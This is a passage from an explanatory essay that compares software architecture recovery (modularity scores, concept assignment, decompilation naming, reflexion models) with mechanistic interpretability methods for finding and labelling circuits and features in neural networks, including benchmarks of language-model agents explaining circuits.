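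Zhang and colleagues' own method, SARIF, recovered trio exactly. It combines dependencies, words and folders, and gives different kinds of dependency different weights. The researchers searched for weights that made 100 popular projects in each programming language divide most cleanly into clusters, but these are not necessarily the weights that best reveal a program's design. Some of them are odd given the method's rationale, which is that function calls reveal more about a design than most other links. One call-like type received 9.33, but the type labelled plain "Call" received only 0.177.

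Programmers' choices, such as names and packages, can matter more than the dependencies or the grouping algorithm. *Embedding Software Intent* (He, Huai and colleagues, 2025) grouped the code of 20 Java projects using only full class names, such as `shop.checkout.TaxCalculator`. A language model converted each name into a list of numbers, and a standard algorithm grouped similar lists. This beat four older methods by 11 to 21 points on a2a, and adding the complete code of each class made the results worse. But a full class name includes the class's package, and the method's last step forces classes from the same package together, so much of its success may come from reusing a grouping that the developers had already made.

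### What a modularity score rewards

Bunch's search depends on its modularity score. TurboMQ, one version of that score, first calculates a factor for each cluster $i$:

$$CF_i = \frac{\mu_i}{\mu_i + 0.5\sum_j(\varepsilon_{ij}+\varepsilon_{ji})}$$

The number $\mu_i$ counts the dependencies inside the cluster, and the sum counts those that cross between it and any other cluster, in either direction. A cluster with no outside dependencies scores 1. TurboMQ is the total for all $k$ clusters:

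$$\text{TurboMQ} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} CF_i$$

If a program has two clusters, each with 4 internal dependencies, and 2 dependencies between them, each cluster scores $4/(4 + 0.5 \times 2) = 0.8$, for a total TurboMQ of 1.6. Merging them into one cluster, with 10 internal dependencies and no external ones, lowers TurboMQ to 1.0.

This total tends to grow with the number of clusters. The clustering method ACDC divided Chromium into more than 2,000 clusters, although the approved design had 67, and its TurboMQ score was 400 times higher than those of other methods. Lutellier and colleagues corrected for this by dividing the total by the number of clusters. In the small example, the separate clusters average 0.8 and the merged one still scores 1.0, so merging raises the normalised score. A design that puts the whole program in one cluster gets a perfect score.

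The modularity score can also rise when real dependencies are left out, which would mislead an engineer who looked only at that score. When the researchers dropped the run-time calls from ArchStudio's list, the dependencies fell into disconnected pieces that were easy to separate. The quicker version of Bunch scored 85% on normalised TurboMQ, up from 74% with those calls linked to the general class, but its a2a score fell from 81% to 75%.

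### Rival units in a trained network

A transformer's layout shows which dependencies are possible, but it rules out almost none. Bash has 373 files, so there are 138,756 possible one-way links between different files. Symbol analysis found 2,481 of these, less than 2%. OpenAI's early language model GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads and 12 MLP blocks, each block containing all the neurons in one layer. The heads and blocks all share the residual stream, so every one of the 11,298 possible links from a head or block to a later one exists. The dominator pattern would find nothing in such a graph, because every head and block can read the original input directly.

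Researchers therefore have to find which links matter, usually for one behaviour at a time, and decide what units the links connect. Files are a natural choice for a program because programmers made them to hold related code. For networks, *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (2026) describes the choice of unit as still under debate.

Attention heads and MLP blocks are convenient units because the layout already defines them and there are fairly few. Single neurons are much smaller units, but one neuron can serve several features. For example, a layer of four neurons can represent six features if each feature activates a different pair, and each neuron then takes part in three features. Later layers can use the active pair to identify the feature, as long as features rarely occur together. If one feature activates neurons 1 and 2 while another activates 3 and 4, all four neurons are active, and the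 result is the same when the two features present use pairs 1 and 3 and 2 and 4.

Researchers call this superposition and use sparse autoencoders to try to undo it. In the small example, a successful autoencoder would produce six dictionary features, one for each pair of neurons. Real autoencoders don't reproduce the activations perfectly, so some of the network's computation ends up in an error term that nobody can interpret. With parameter decomposition, researchers try to divide the weights into parts instead.

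| Unit | What fixes its boundaries | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Attention head or MLP block | The network layout | Many unrelated tasks can use the same one |
| Neuron | The network layout | It can serve several features |
| Dictionary feature | A second network trained on the activations | The reconstruction leaves errors |
| Parameter component | A search for parts of the weights that the network can often do without | So far practical only for small language models |

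### How researchers extract a circuit

Most circuit-discovery methods compare two nearly identical inputs. For example, a language model should score "are" higher than "is" after "The parents", and the reverse after "The parent". Researchers can take an activation from the run on "The parent", insert it into the run on "The parents", and measure how much the scores change. If they hardly change, that activation probably doesn't carry the information about whether the subject is singular or plural. This is a form of ablation, which means replacing internal values with zeros, averages or values from another input.

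Automatic Circuit Discovery, or ACDC (circuits), applies this test to one link at a time. It shares only its initials with the clustering algorithm. The procedure is:

1. Build the graph of all the units and all the links between them.
2. Start at the output and work backwards through the layers.
3. For each link, replace the value it carries with the value from the other input.
4. Measure how much the network's output changes, typically with KL divergence, a measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities.
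5. Remove the link for good if the change is below a threshold, and restore it otherwise.

The links that survive form the circuit. Each test requires running the network again, so even GPT-2 small needs thousands of runs. The order of testing can matter too. If either of two links can carry the information alone, the algorithm removes the one it tests first, because the other still works. It then keeps the second, so the circuit doesn't show that the network had two routes.

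Edge attribution patching avoids most of the runs by estimating what each replacement would do. Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, give the score for a link from unit $u$ to unit $v$ as

$$s(u \to v) = (x_u - x_u')^{\top}\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial x_v}$$

The first factor is the difference between the sending unit's values on the two inputs. The second is the slope of the output measure $\mathcal{L}$, or how fast it changes as the signal into the receiving unit changes. If the values differ by 2 and the slope is 0.3, the estimated effect is 0.6. One backward pass, a calculation that runs from the network's output to its input, gives the slopes for all the links, so the method scores the whole graph at once.

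A slope describes only small changes, which can make the estimate badly wrong. Suppose the output equals a value up to 1 and stays at 1 above that. Replacing a value of 3 from one input with a value of 0 from the other lowers the output from 1 to 0. But the slope at 3 is zero, so edge attribution patching gives the link a score of zero. A variant, EAP-IG, averages the slope at several points between the two inputs. The slope is 1 for a third of the way and 0 for the rest, so the average is $1/3$, and multiplying it by the difference of 3 gives the correct drop of 1.

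Edge pruning gives each link a mask, a number between 0 and 1 that controls how much of the original value gets through. Training adjusts all the masks together, while the network's own weights stay fixed, to keep the output close to the original with as few open links as possible. Researchers then keep the links whose masks are near 1 and discard the rest. Training the masks together means the method can account for links that substitute for each other, but it requires a training run for each behaviour. The balance between accuracy and circuit size depends on how heavily the researcher penalises open links.

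Methods that use less compute usually give larger circuits. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) finds that EAP-IG needs 1.5 to 5 times as many links as ACDC (circuits) to reach similar faithfulness. Faithfulness is how closely a circuit reproduces the whole network's output when researchers ablate everything outside it.

### How circuits change with the unit and the method

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, extracted circuits for six tasks in five language models, first from heads and MLP blocks and then from single neurons. The tasks included addition, logic and school science questions. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they selected the 10% of units with the highest scores. They defined the task's circuit as the units selected for at least half of the examples.

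The task circuit found with EAP-IG typically covered 88.6% of the units selected for an individual example when the units were heads and blocks, but only 3.9% when they were neurons. Circuits of heads and blocks were thus much more consistent across examples, but they were not very specific to the task. Ablating a task's own circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 points more than ablating another task's circuit, compared with 29.4 points more for neurons.

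The large units overlapped because many tasks used the same MLP blocks. In Llama-3.2-3B, 14 of the 17 units that belonged to all six circuits were MLP blocks. A software engineer might recognise these shared units as the network's equivalent of the "Support" cluster. Much of Libxml2 needs a routine that compares two pieces of text, but finding that routine does little to explain how any one component works. In a test on one model, dictionary features behaved much like neurons, although they might have been expected to combine consistency with specificity.

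*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a small change in where researchers read the neurons can greatly affect circuit size. Earlier studies that compared neurons with dictionary features had often used the entries of the vector that an MLP block adds to the residual stream, each of which mixes the results of all the block's neurons. Arora and colleagues used each neuron's own value, from before the mixing. On sentences that test subject-verb agreement, this made the circuits about 100 times smaller with the same method of scoring units.

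This is probably because each neuron applies its nonlinear function to its own value, which creates some pressure during training to line up meaningful patterns with single neurons. No similar pressure applies to the individual numbers in the mixed list. Dictionary features still gave somewhat smaller circuits until the researchers also switched the scoring method to relevance patching (RelP), which replaces nonlinear steps with linear approximations before calculating the slopes. With both changes, about 200 neurons reproduced the behaviour almost perfectly, and the advantage of dictionary features disappeared. The test sentences follow a few fixed templates, though, and Li and Subramani's results suggest that on more varied inputs, the relevant neurons differ a lot from one example to the next.

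The scoring method can change a circuit more than the task does. Li and Subramani divided the number of units two circuits share by the number that appear in either one, so identical circuits score 1. EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task, made of heads and blocks, scored 0.23, while EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks scored 0.56. A reader who finds little overlap between two published circuits would need to know which methods produced them before concluding anything about the tasks.

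Methods can also favour different stages of one computation. *Beyond Patching* (November 2026) ranks GPT-2 small's heads by their importance for the name-completion task whose mechanism researchers worked out by hand in 2022. Its new method, SCA, gave the heads that copy the correct name to the output an average rank of 2.3, compared with 6.3 for EAP-IG. But SCA missed some heads that detect repeated names and patterns, and edge attribution patching found them.

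The rule for breaking ties can make two extracted circuits look similar. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained transformers to choose the next step in short logic proofs. They compared an ordinary network with one trained so that 75% of its weights were zero. For each network, they listed the ten attention heads with the most connections in the extracted circuit. The two lists had an overlap of 0.666, about the same as if they shared eight of their ten heads. But many heads had the same number of connections, and the program broke ties in both networks by taking heads in numerical order. When the researchers broke ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.028, or less than one shared head on average. They also compared groups of connections and found an overlap of 0.163, close to the 0.155 expected by chance.

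Other findings held up better. Sheng and Fu's ranking of several training procedures by circuit size stayed the same when they repeated the extraction or represented attention heads differently. They also identified units that the network used for proofs combining several rules but not for the single rules. Ablating all of these units in the sparse network reduced accuracy on the combined proofs from at least 97.5% to between 29.5% and 94.0%, depending on the task, while accuracy on the single rules stayed above 99%. This is evidence that the units help combine rules in that network, a claim that is easier to defend than the claim that two networks share a circuit.

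### Dividing the weights instead of the activations

The methods above select from units that researchers have already chosen. Parameter decomposition instead tries to find the units in the weights. The main argument for it, from *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025), is that training stores a network's mechanisms in its weights, so the weights are a natural place to look for them. Activations show what happened on a particular input, but they don't directly show how the network divides into reusable parts.

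According to *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025), a good decomposition has three properties. The parts add up to the original weights, the network needs as few of them as possible on any one input, and each part is simple. The third requirement is there because a single part containing the whole network would satisfy the first and come close to satisfying the second. The earliest method in this line used parts as large as the entire network, which took too much memory for large models. Its successor divides each table of weights $W$ into much simpler pieces, called subcomponents:

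$$W \approx \sum_c \vec{U}_c \vec{V}_c^{\top}$$

Each subcomponent responds to one direction, $\vec{V}_c$, in the incoming activations and writes in one direction, $\vec{U}_c$. There can be more subcomponents than the table has rows or columns, so the method can in principle separate mechanisms that work on features in superposition.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, from April 2026, extends the approach to a small but complete language model and makes the test for an unnecessary part stricter. If one subcomponent adds 5 to an output and another subtracts 5, removing both changes nothing, so a simple test would classify both as unnecessary, even though removing either one alone changes the result by 5. The new method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), requires the output to stay essentially unchanged when any combination of supposedly unnecessary subcomponents is fully or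 partly removed. There are too many combinations to test them all, so during training VPD tries random ones and also searches for those that change the output most.

When applied to a four-layer transformer with 67 million parameters, VPD produced about 10,000 subcomponents that the model ever used, of which it needed an average of 205 for each token. Many of those in the attention layers spanned several heads. One pair, for instance, worked together to detect "it" followed by a form of "to be". If that is typical, attention heads resemble folders that someone created before writing any code. They restrict where parts can go but don't necessarily keep related parts together.

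The decomposition is still rough. When the researchers ablated unnecessary subcomponents at random, the model predicted text about as well as the original had after 27% of its training. Ablations chosen to cause harm did more damage. Searching for them for 20 steps produced a KL divergence of 0.83 from the original output, and 160 steps produced 25.3, at which point the output was nothing like the original. Some of the subcomponents that VPD marks as unnecessary clearly matter in certain combinations. The researchers also developed an algorithm for grouping subcomponents into larger components, the step most similar to clustering files, but rarely used it because they could usually interpret the subcomponents individually.

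### Whether better input matters as much for networks

Given Lutellier and colleagues' results, an engineer should check the dependency list before trying a cleverer clustering algorithm. Something similar holds for neural networks. Arora and colleagues made circuits 100 times smaller by reading neurons at a different point, and a better scoring method brought a further improvement. Li and Subramani got nearly opposite results about consistency and specificity by changing only the size of the units. A researcher who compares circuit-discovery algorithms on a single kind of unit could easily miss a larger effect from the choice of unit.

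The evidence doesn't show that the input matters more than the algorithm, though, since two scoring methods applied to the same units gave circuits with an overlap of only 0.23. Input and algorithm are also harder to separate in networks than in code. A symbol dependency exists before anyone runs Bunch, whereas the strength of a link in a network is estimated by the discovery method itself. Dictionary features and parameter subcomponents also come from earlier algorithms that make their own errors.

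The larger difference is that Lutellier and colleagues could check in the code whether `checkout.c` really calls a function in `tax.c`, but no similar check can show whether a neuron or an attention head is the right unit for a neural network. Small circuits are easier to study, but their size doesn't show that the network divides its work the same way. VPD uses a more demanding test, which requires that unnecessary parts be removable in any combination, but its own subcomponents don't yet pass it.

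Link strengths are easier to verify once researchers have settled on the units. They can take a random sample of the links that edge attribution patching has scored, replace the value each link carries in the running network, and compare the actual change with the estimate. Checking 343 links, as many as Lutellier and colleagues checked by hand, would take only a few hundred runs per pair of inputs.

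## Saying what each part is for

After grouping `tax.c`, `discount.c` and `shipping.c` into a cluster, someone still has to work out that together they calculate what a customer owes. In the same way, after identifying the heads and neurons in a circuit, someone still has to work out what each one contributes.

### The concept assignment problem

*The Concept Assignment Problem in Program Understanding* (Biggerstaff, Mitbander and Webster, 1993) gives the example of a line from an airline program, `if (seat = request(flight)) && available(seat) then reserve(seat,customer)`. A person would say that this line "reserves an airline seat". The computer needs only the code, but a maintainer needs both the code and the description, and has to know which code goes with which idea. The concept assignment problem is the problem of finding such ideas and matching them to code.

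Some ideas are easy to find automatically. Sorting a list means carrying out certain steps, so a tool can look for those steps. Reserving a seat is harder to find because nothing in the steps is specific to seats. If someone replaced the names in the airline code with `x1` and `f2`, the same line could just as well be reserving a hotel room.

Biggerstaff and colleagues therefore argued that no algorithm can get from code to ideas like this with certainty. People do it by plausible reasoning, collecting clues until they are fairly confident. The clues include names, comments, which lines the programmer put next to each other, and what the reader has already worked out about nearby code. Readers also need to know the subject to recognise what the clues point to.

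One example is a group of variables in a window system written in C, with names such as `brkpts`, `brkat` and `nbrkpts`. Anyone can guess from the names that these belong together, but a reader who knows about debuggers can also work out what they are for. To pause a program at a chosen instruction, a debugger typically saves that instruction, overwrites it with one that triggers an interrupt, and later puts the original back. The reader therefore expects the program to store the saved instructions, their locations and a count, which matches the three variables.

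The same reader also expects a function that responds to the interrupt. The debugger code doesn't call this function, because the hardware starts it directly. But the function has to use the breakpoint variables too, so the reader can search for other functions that use them. The search turns up `bpint3`, and reading its code confirms the guess.

DESIRE, the researchers' system, mostly left the reasoning to people. It had a search tool, a graphical browser for calls between functions, and a slicer, which showed only the code relevant to what the user had selected. An experimental addition, DM-TAO, was meant to assign the concepts automatically. It was a small neural network in which people had named every node in advance. Some nodes responded to words and patterns in the code and passed activation along weighted links to nodes for concepts such as "breakpoint location". If a concept's activation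 passed a threshold, DM-TAO proposed that concept to the user, whose feedback adjusted the weights.

In one test, the researchers went through about 600 lines of code by hand and listed the 27 most important concepts. DM-TAO identified 20 of them and proposed three wrong ones. Its network contained only 20 of the 27, so it was probably limited only by which concepts its builders had included in the network. It also tended to add a vaguer concept to the right one, such as "data holder" alongside "queue". The researchers considered these small experiments promising but not definitive.

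By 1992, seven companies were using DESIRE, without DM-TAO, at more than a dozen sites. Most users were in a hurry to get unfamiliar code running, so they looked up what they needed and rarely used the tool for grouping functions into modules. Only those redesigning a whole system used everything.

### Whether people agree on where a concept is

People can agree on what a program does and still disagree about which code does it. Robillard, Shepherd and colleagues (2007), in *An Empirical Study of the Concept Assignment Problem*, picked 16 features of four Java programs, such as shuffling songs in a music player and placing a bid in an auction tool. For each feature, three people explored the code and listed the functions and variables they thought a developer would need to know about before changing it. In total, 23 people produced 48 lists. The agreement between two lists, $m_1$ and $m_2$,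 is

$$\frac{2\,|m_1 \cap m_2|}{|m_1| + |m_2|}$$

If one person lists 10 items, another lists 20, and 6 items are on both lists, the agreement is $12/30$, or 40%. The average in the study was 34%. The three people listed an average of 29.4 different items between them for each feature, but only 2.4 of those were on all three lists. Agreement was highest, at 61%, for downloading thumbnail images in the auction tool. It was zero for undoing the creation of a node in a mind-mapping program, where the three people listed 16, 3 and 9 items with none in common.

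The study probably understates how much people would agree in practice. The instructions discouraged lists much longer than 20 items, so two people could have chosen different parts of a larger correct answer. The researchers also didn't record anyone's experience, and they suggested spending at most an hour on each feature. Still, the participants had readable code, with names and comments, and knew which feature they were looking for.

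In Li and Subramani's study, two methods' circuits for the same task also overlapped little, with a score of 0.23. On their stricter formula, 34% agreement would be about 0.2. The two studies are too different for a close comparison, but low overlap between two accounts of where something happens is evidently normal even in code that people wrote.

### Names that the binary doesn't contain

Reverse engineers who work on binaries usually have to supply the names themselves. Shimane, Yoda and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Decompilation*, sorted 394 studies by which part of decompilation they addressed, and by whether they relied mainly on classical program analysis or on machine learning. Four of the categories show a clear trend:

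| What the method recovers | Classical studies | Machine-learning studies |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions in a form that doesn't depend on the processor | 58 | 3 |
| Loops and conditions | 28 | 1 |
| Types, such as whole number or text | 29 | 16 |
| Names of functions and variables | 11 | 31 |

These counts show where researchers use each approach, not how well it works. But Shimane and colleagues connect the trend to how much the binary constrains the answer. If a decompiler gets a loop wrong, the recovered program usually behaves differently from the original, so a test can catch the mistake. The instructions constrain types less, ruling out some but often leaving several possible.

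A program's behavior hardly constrains the names in it. Renaming `createDimensions`, the function that finds two factors of a number, to `findFactors` or even `bookFlight` would not change what it does, so no test run can show which name is right. A model can still guess well, because programmers tend to give similar code similar names, but then the name comes partly from other people's programs.

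The usual way of scoring such guesses doesn't remove this problem. Of the 31 machine-learning studies on names, 30 compared at least some of their output with reference answers, typically the original names. A model that has learned programmers' habits does well on such a test but could still mislead an analyst about a program with an unusual purpose. It might also lose points for `findFactors`, which is arguably clearer than the original.

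### How researchers label a network's features

No programmer named a network's features, so researchers infer what a feature represents from the inputs that activate it. *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) reports that Bills and colleagues automated this in 2023 by having GPT-4 describe neurons from text that strongly activated them, and that others soon applied similar methods to dictionary features.

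To label a feature, researchers run the network on a lot of text, collect excerpts in which the feature is active, and ask a language model for a short description. They test the description by giving it alone to a second model, which has to predict where the feature is active in new text. *Group-SAE* (2024) used two forms of this test. In detection, the second model identifies which excerpts activate the feature, and in fuzzing, it identifies which tokens do.

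A plausible label can be too narrow. Suppose the ten excerpts that activate a feature most strongly are all about sales tax, so the first model labels it "sales tax". If the feature also responds weakly to tips, discounts and interest rates, a better label would be "percentages of an amount of money". A test that used only strong activations would miss the problem. *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability* (2025) therefore drew its 40 examples per feature equally from ten levels of activation, and measured how accurate the labels were at different levels. At the weaker levels, labels remained more accurate for transcoders, which imitate what an MLP block computes, than for sparse autoencoders, which reconstruct activations.

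A label can also be too broad. If a feature responds only to sales tax and the label is "money", the second model will still do well at telling the feature's excerpts from random text about football or gardening. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a stricter test that adds up to 50 excerpts in which the feature is inactive but a similar feature is active. For the sales tax feature, one of these could be an excerpt about income tax. Two models from different companies each wrote labels and tested the other's. The score is the probability that the tester ranks a randomly chosen active excerpt above a randomly chosen inactive one, so guessing would give 0.5.

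Even a label that passes all these tests only describes when the feature is active. The network might not use the feature, or might use it for something the label doesn't suggest. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) proposes also checking labels by intervention. Removing the features labelled as relevant to a task should hurt performance about as much as ablating the whole activation. If a label ties a feature to some property of the input, adding or removing the feature should make the network behave as though that property had changed.

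### Language models that describe programs

Language models have the broad background knowledge that DM-TAO lacked. *Semantic-Enhanced Automatic Refinement of Architecture Recovery Results Using LLMs* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents SemRef, a method that uses this knowledge to correct the clusters that older tools produce. A language model first summarises each file, then splits clusters that seem to do several jobs and merges single-file clusters that belong together.

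SemRef next looks for files that depend more on another cluster than on their own. A dependency on a file that many others use counts for less, since that file may be a general utility. The language model reads the summaries and decides whether to move each suspect file. SemRef then arranges the clusters in a hierarchy, summarises each level, and repeats its corrections until nothing changes.

The researchers ran ten versions of older tools on nine programs and gave all 90 results to SemRef. SemRef moved every result closer to the approved design on all five measures. The average MoJoFM score rose from 39% to 67%, even though the language model was GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. Processing Chromium's 46,498 files would have cost $2.72 at January 2025 prices.

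These scores measure how well the files are grouped. They don't directly measure whether the names and summaries are right, and the evidence for that is one example from Bash. An older tool had scattered the six files that handle background jobs across three clusters. SemRef put them together, called the cluster "Job Manager", and wrote a summary similar to the developers' own description. It did less well on an approved component called "general", which it broke into several parts. The researchers defend this split because some of the parts, such as "Command Executor", have important jobs of their own.

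Bash is also famous, so the model might have remembered its design. The researchers told it to ignore the project's background when summarising files, but it may not have been able to. The approved designs for six of the nine programs, including Bash, came out before the model's knowledge cutoff. On four of the five measures, improvement didn't differ significantly between programs, which the researchers take as evidence that leakage had little effect. But with only nine programs, the comparison could easily have missed a moderate effect.

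*ArchAgent* (Pan, Mao and colleagues, 2026) is meant to produce something closer to what a maintainer would want to read. It summarises files using their dependencies, finds the points where the program starts, and traces what each one leads to. From this it writes an overview and draws diagrams, which it merges into one.

The main test used eight large open-source projects with published architecture documents. Thirty senior engineers compared each generated diagram with the published one, marked every layer, component and connection as true or false, and added anything missing. ArchAgent had an average F1 score of 0.966, compared with 0.860 for DeepWiki, a commercial tool. The F1 score combines how much of a diagram is correct with how much of the reference it covers.

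The high score is less impressive than it looks because ArchAgent reads a project's documentation as well as its code, and Pan and colleagues don't report whether they removed the documents that contained the answers. Those documents may also have been in the language model's training data. The paper doesn't break down the mistakes by type, so it's unclear whether wrong names were more common than wrong connections.

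Another experiment avoids most of these problems because each engineer supplied a repository they had developed at work. The engineers scored the diagrams for accuracy and for how well they captured the code's business purpose. Giving ArchAgent information about which other services the code communicated with raised the combined score by 0.11 with one language model and 0.07 with another. This suggests that understanding a program's purpose partly requires information from outside the program.

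### Language models that describe circuits

Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, tested whether language models can do the same job for circuits. Their benchmark, AgenticInterpBench, has 84 circuits with 163 labelled components in all. The circuits come from small transformers that other researchers trained to follow known programs, so each component's role is known.

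One of the networks outputs the fraction of tokens so far that are "x". Given "c", "x", "a", it should output 0, 1/2, 1/3. An MLP block in the first layer detects whether each token is an "x", and an attention head in the second layer computes the fraction. The model being tested receives the circuit and some example inputs and outputs. It has to describe each component, give each one of five role tags, such as "indicator" for the MLP block or "aggregator" for the attention head, and describe what the whole network does.

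The researchers' agent, HyVE, examines one component at a time. It writes code to observe the component's activations, proposes a role for the component, and designs an experiment to test the proposal. If the experiment refutes the proposal, HyVE tries again, up to three times. Two language models graded each description, and the lower grade counted. On a sample, their grades agreed well with those of human judges.

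| Model running HyVE | Correct role tags | Description quality (0 to 1) | Correct account of the task | Code that ran without errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 79% | 0.58 | 75% | 93% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 0.59 | 83% | 80% |
| GPT-5.4 | 74% | 0.46 | 63% | 52% |
| Qwen-3-Coder-30B | 67% | 0.25 | 25% | 62% |

The role tags are easier to guess than they seem. The benchmark has 43 attention heads, and the same number of components are tagged "aggregator" or "router". If heads have only those two tags, a model could call every head an aggregator and every MLP block a "mapper", the most common of the remaining tags, and be right 64% of the time, which is barely worse than Qwen's 67%. The written descriptions are more informative, and even the best model got little more than half of the available points on them.

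The three stronger models rarely proposed anything that went beyond their observations. Their experiments were weaker than their proposals. GPT-5.4 designed the best experiments, but nearly half of its code failed to run, often because of ordinary programming mistakes. Claude's code nearly always ran, but its experiments more often tested only part of the claim.

Results were different on Llama-3-8B, a naturally trained network. Khan and colleagues gave HyVE ten components that an earlier study had linked to adding three numbers. Claude described eight correctly and got two partly right, and GPT-5.4 described six correctly and got three partly right. Gemini, which had been best at working out tasks on the benchmark, got seven wrong.

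Gemini's usual mistake was to treat a sign of the answer as a cause of it. Some of the heads wrote values that looked like the correct sum, but ablating them made little difference. Intervention tests for feature labels are supposed to catch this mistake. Ten components from one circuit are too few to rank the models, but anyone who only observes activations could easily make the same mistake.

### Telling a recovered meaning from an invented one

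*Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights* describes an experiment that separated the two. Claude Opus 5.5 received every weight of a small image classifier as text, about 125,000 numbers, and had to work out what sort of images the network classified without running any code.

Some of the classifiers were trained on CIFAR-10, a well-known collection of small photographs in ten classes, four of vehicles and six of animals. Claude noticed that the weights in the last layer separated outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9 from the rest. Those are the usual positions of the vehicle classes in CIFAR-10, and Claude correctly named the collection. In one answer, it acknowledged that the weights alone did not give the class names: "The weights show which outputs pair up, but not which member is which."

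The experimenter then moved the vehicles to outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7 without changing what the network had learned. Claude found the new grouping, so it was reading the weights. But it assumed that the classes were still in their usual order, so it misidentified all nine pairs of classes that it interpreted, including automobile and truck, which it took for deer and horse.

Claude made a similar mistake with a network that classified satellite images with 99.57% accuracy. It correctly found that a feature for dark green favoured output 4, which stood for trees, but decided with 70% confidence that the images were photographs of animals and that output 4 was "frog". The experiment covered one model, mostly with a single run per network, and working through that many weights without a calculator may be too hard for any reader. But the errors follow the same pattern as those in the decompilation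 studies. Claude took the names from memory, although the weights constrained the grouping.

Reordering the outputs worked as a test because it changed the right answer but not the answer a reader would expect. An engineer could similarly test a model that describes code by swapping the names and comments of two components throughout a program. If the description of each component moves with its name, the model is repeating the labels. That would be acceptable for a quick overview of a well-maintained program, but not for checking whether the names are still accurate.

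It also helps to know how well a model does without examining the component. Khan and colleagues gave 31 of their circuits to Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, which identified the task as often as HyVE did. It ran an experiment on the network's internals in only 15 cases. In four of the others, it worked out the task from the example inputs and outputs without loading the network. A similar baseline for ArchAgent would be to give its language model only the names of the eight famous projects and ask for their designs.

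When a description comes with an experiment, the result has to depend on the part of the claim that is in doubt. One benchmark network flags words from a list of spam keywords. An agent proposed that the first MLP block recognised spam by combining information from earlier tokens, and planned to test this by disrupting the block and checking whether performance fell. But performance would also fall if the block recognised each keyword on its own, which is what it does. Changing the earlier tokens while leaving the keyword in place would have distinguished the two explanations.

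## Testing a proposed model against the system

After grouping a program's files and working out what each group is for, an engineer has a proposed design that may still be wrong. A researcher with a labelled circuit is in the same position. Software engineers can check a design by listing which parts should use which others and comparing that list with the code.

### Comparing a drawing with the code

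Engineers often reason about programs using sketches of boxes and arrows. Murphy, Notkin and Sullivan (1995), in *Software Reflexion Models*, point out that such sketches are almost always inaccurate, and offer a way to use them anyway. A reflexion model is a comparison of an engineer's hand-drawn design with the dependencies found in the code. Clustering tools propose a new design, whereas here the engineer keeps the old sketch and finds out where it is wrong. The procedure is:

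1. Draw the components that matter for the task, with an arrow wherever one should use another.
2. Extract the dependencies from the code, for example a list of all function calls.
3. Write a map that assigns code to components, mostly by file or folder name.
4. Replace both ends of each dependency with their components, and compare the resulting arrows with the drawn ones.
5. Investigate the differences, revise the drawing, the map or the list of dependencies, and repeat.

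Suppose a calculator program has a Parser, which turns text such as "2 + 3" into a structure that the program can work with, an Evaluator, which calculates the answer, and a Printer, which displays it. The engineer expects the Parser to call the Evaluator and the Evaluator to call the Printer. The engineer also expects the Parser to call the Printer directly when someone types nonsense. A three-line map assigns files to components by their names. Leaving aside calls within a component, the comparison gives:

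| Link | Drawn? | Calls in the code | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parser → Evaluator | Yes | 40 | Convergence |
| Evaluator → Printer | Yes | 12 | Convergence |
| Parser → Printer | Yes | 0 | Absence |
| Printer → Parser | No | 3 | Divergence |

If $H$ is the set of drawn links and $S$ is the set of links that the code produces after mapping, then

$$\text{convergences} = H \cap S, \qquad \text{divergences} = S \setminus H, \qquad \text{absences} = H \setminus S$$

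The number of calls doesn't affect the result, so a single call from Parser to Evaluator would have counted as a convergence too. But the engineer can use the numbers to decide where to look first, and can list the individual calls behind any arrow.

In this example, the three calls from Printer to Parser might all go to `skip_spaces`, a small text function that happens to be in a parser file. The engineer could then add a Utilities component to the drawing and map the function to it. *Extending and Managing Software Reflexion Models* (Murphy, Notkin and Sullivan, 1997) describes a similar revision for the compiler gcc. The optimisation code seemed to depend on the parsing code, but one of the calls went to `oballoc`, a utility function in a file that the engineer had assigned to parsing.

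The absence is harder to interpret. Perhaps the Evaluator reports typing errors, in which case the drawing is wrong. But the code that displays errors could also be in a file that the map doesn't mention, or the Parser could call it in a way that the extraction tool can't detect. Notkin's lecture *Evolution (B)* reports that a tool that only read the code of Mosaic, an early web browser, missed 49% of the 1,872 calls that a profiler recorded while the browser ran. Murphy and colleagues therefore let engineers add recorded calls to the list.

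The first comparison can be quick. An expert on virtual memory, the part of an operating system that manages what each program can keep in memory, used the method on NetBSD, an unfamiliar system with about 250,000 lines of C. The expert drew the usual design for such systems and wrote a seven-line map, then computed several reflexion models in a one-hour session, using a list of calls that had already been extracted. One model showed unexpected calls from the file system to the pager, which moves data between memory and disk. After reading those calls, the expert concluded that the file system contained optimisations that relied on information from the pager, which anyone planning to change either component would need to know.

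Murphy and colleagues also report a 6,000-line subsystem that matched its design documents completely. By contrast, a small compiler that students at the University of Washington found hard to change had unexpected links between nearly every pair of components, which partly explained the difficulty.

### Four weeks with Excel

The largest program in these early reports was Microsoft Excel, which then had about 1.2 million lines of C. As an experiment, an engineer who had been at Microsoft for more than ten years wanted to identify and extract components from it. Murphy and Notkin (1997) report in *Reengineering with reflexion models* that the engineer produced a first reflexion model in a day and spent four weeks refining it.

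The first drawing had 13 components and about 19 links. According to Notkin, 15 of the expected links existed in the code and 4 did not, but the code also contained 83 links that the engineer had not drawn. The map then had 170 entries and covered only 61% of the 77,746 extracted calls. By the end, the engineer's model covered 99% of 131,042 calls and uses of shared data. Accounts of the final map's size range from about 1,000 entries to more than 1,600.

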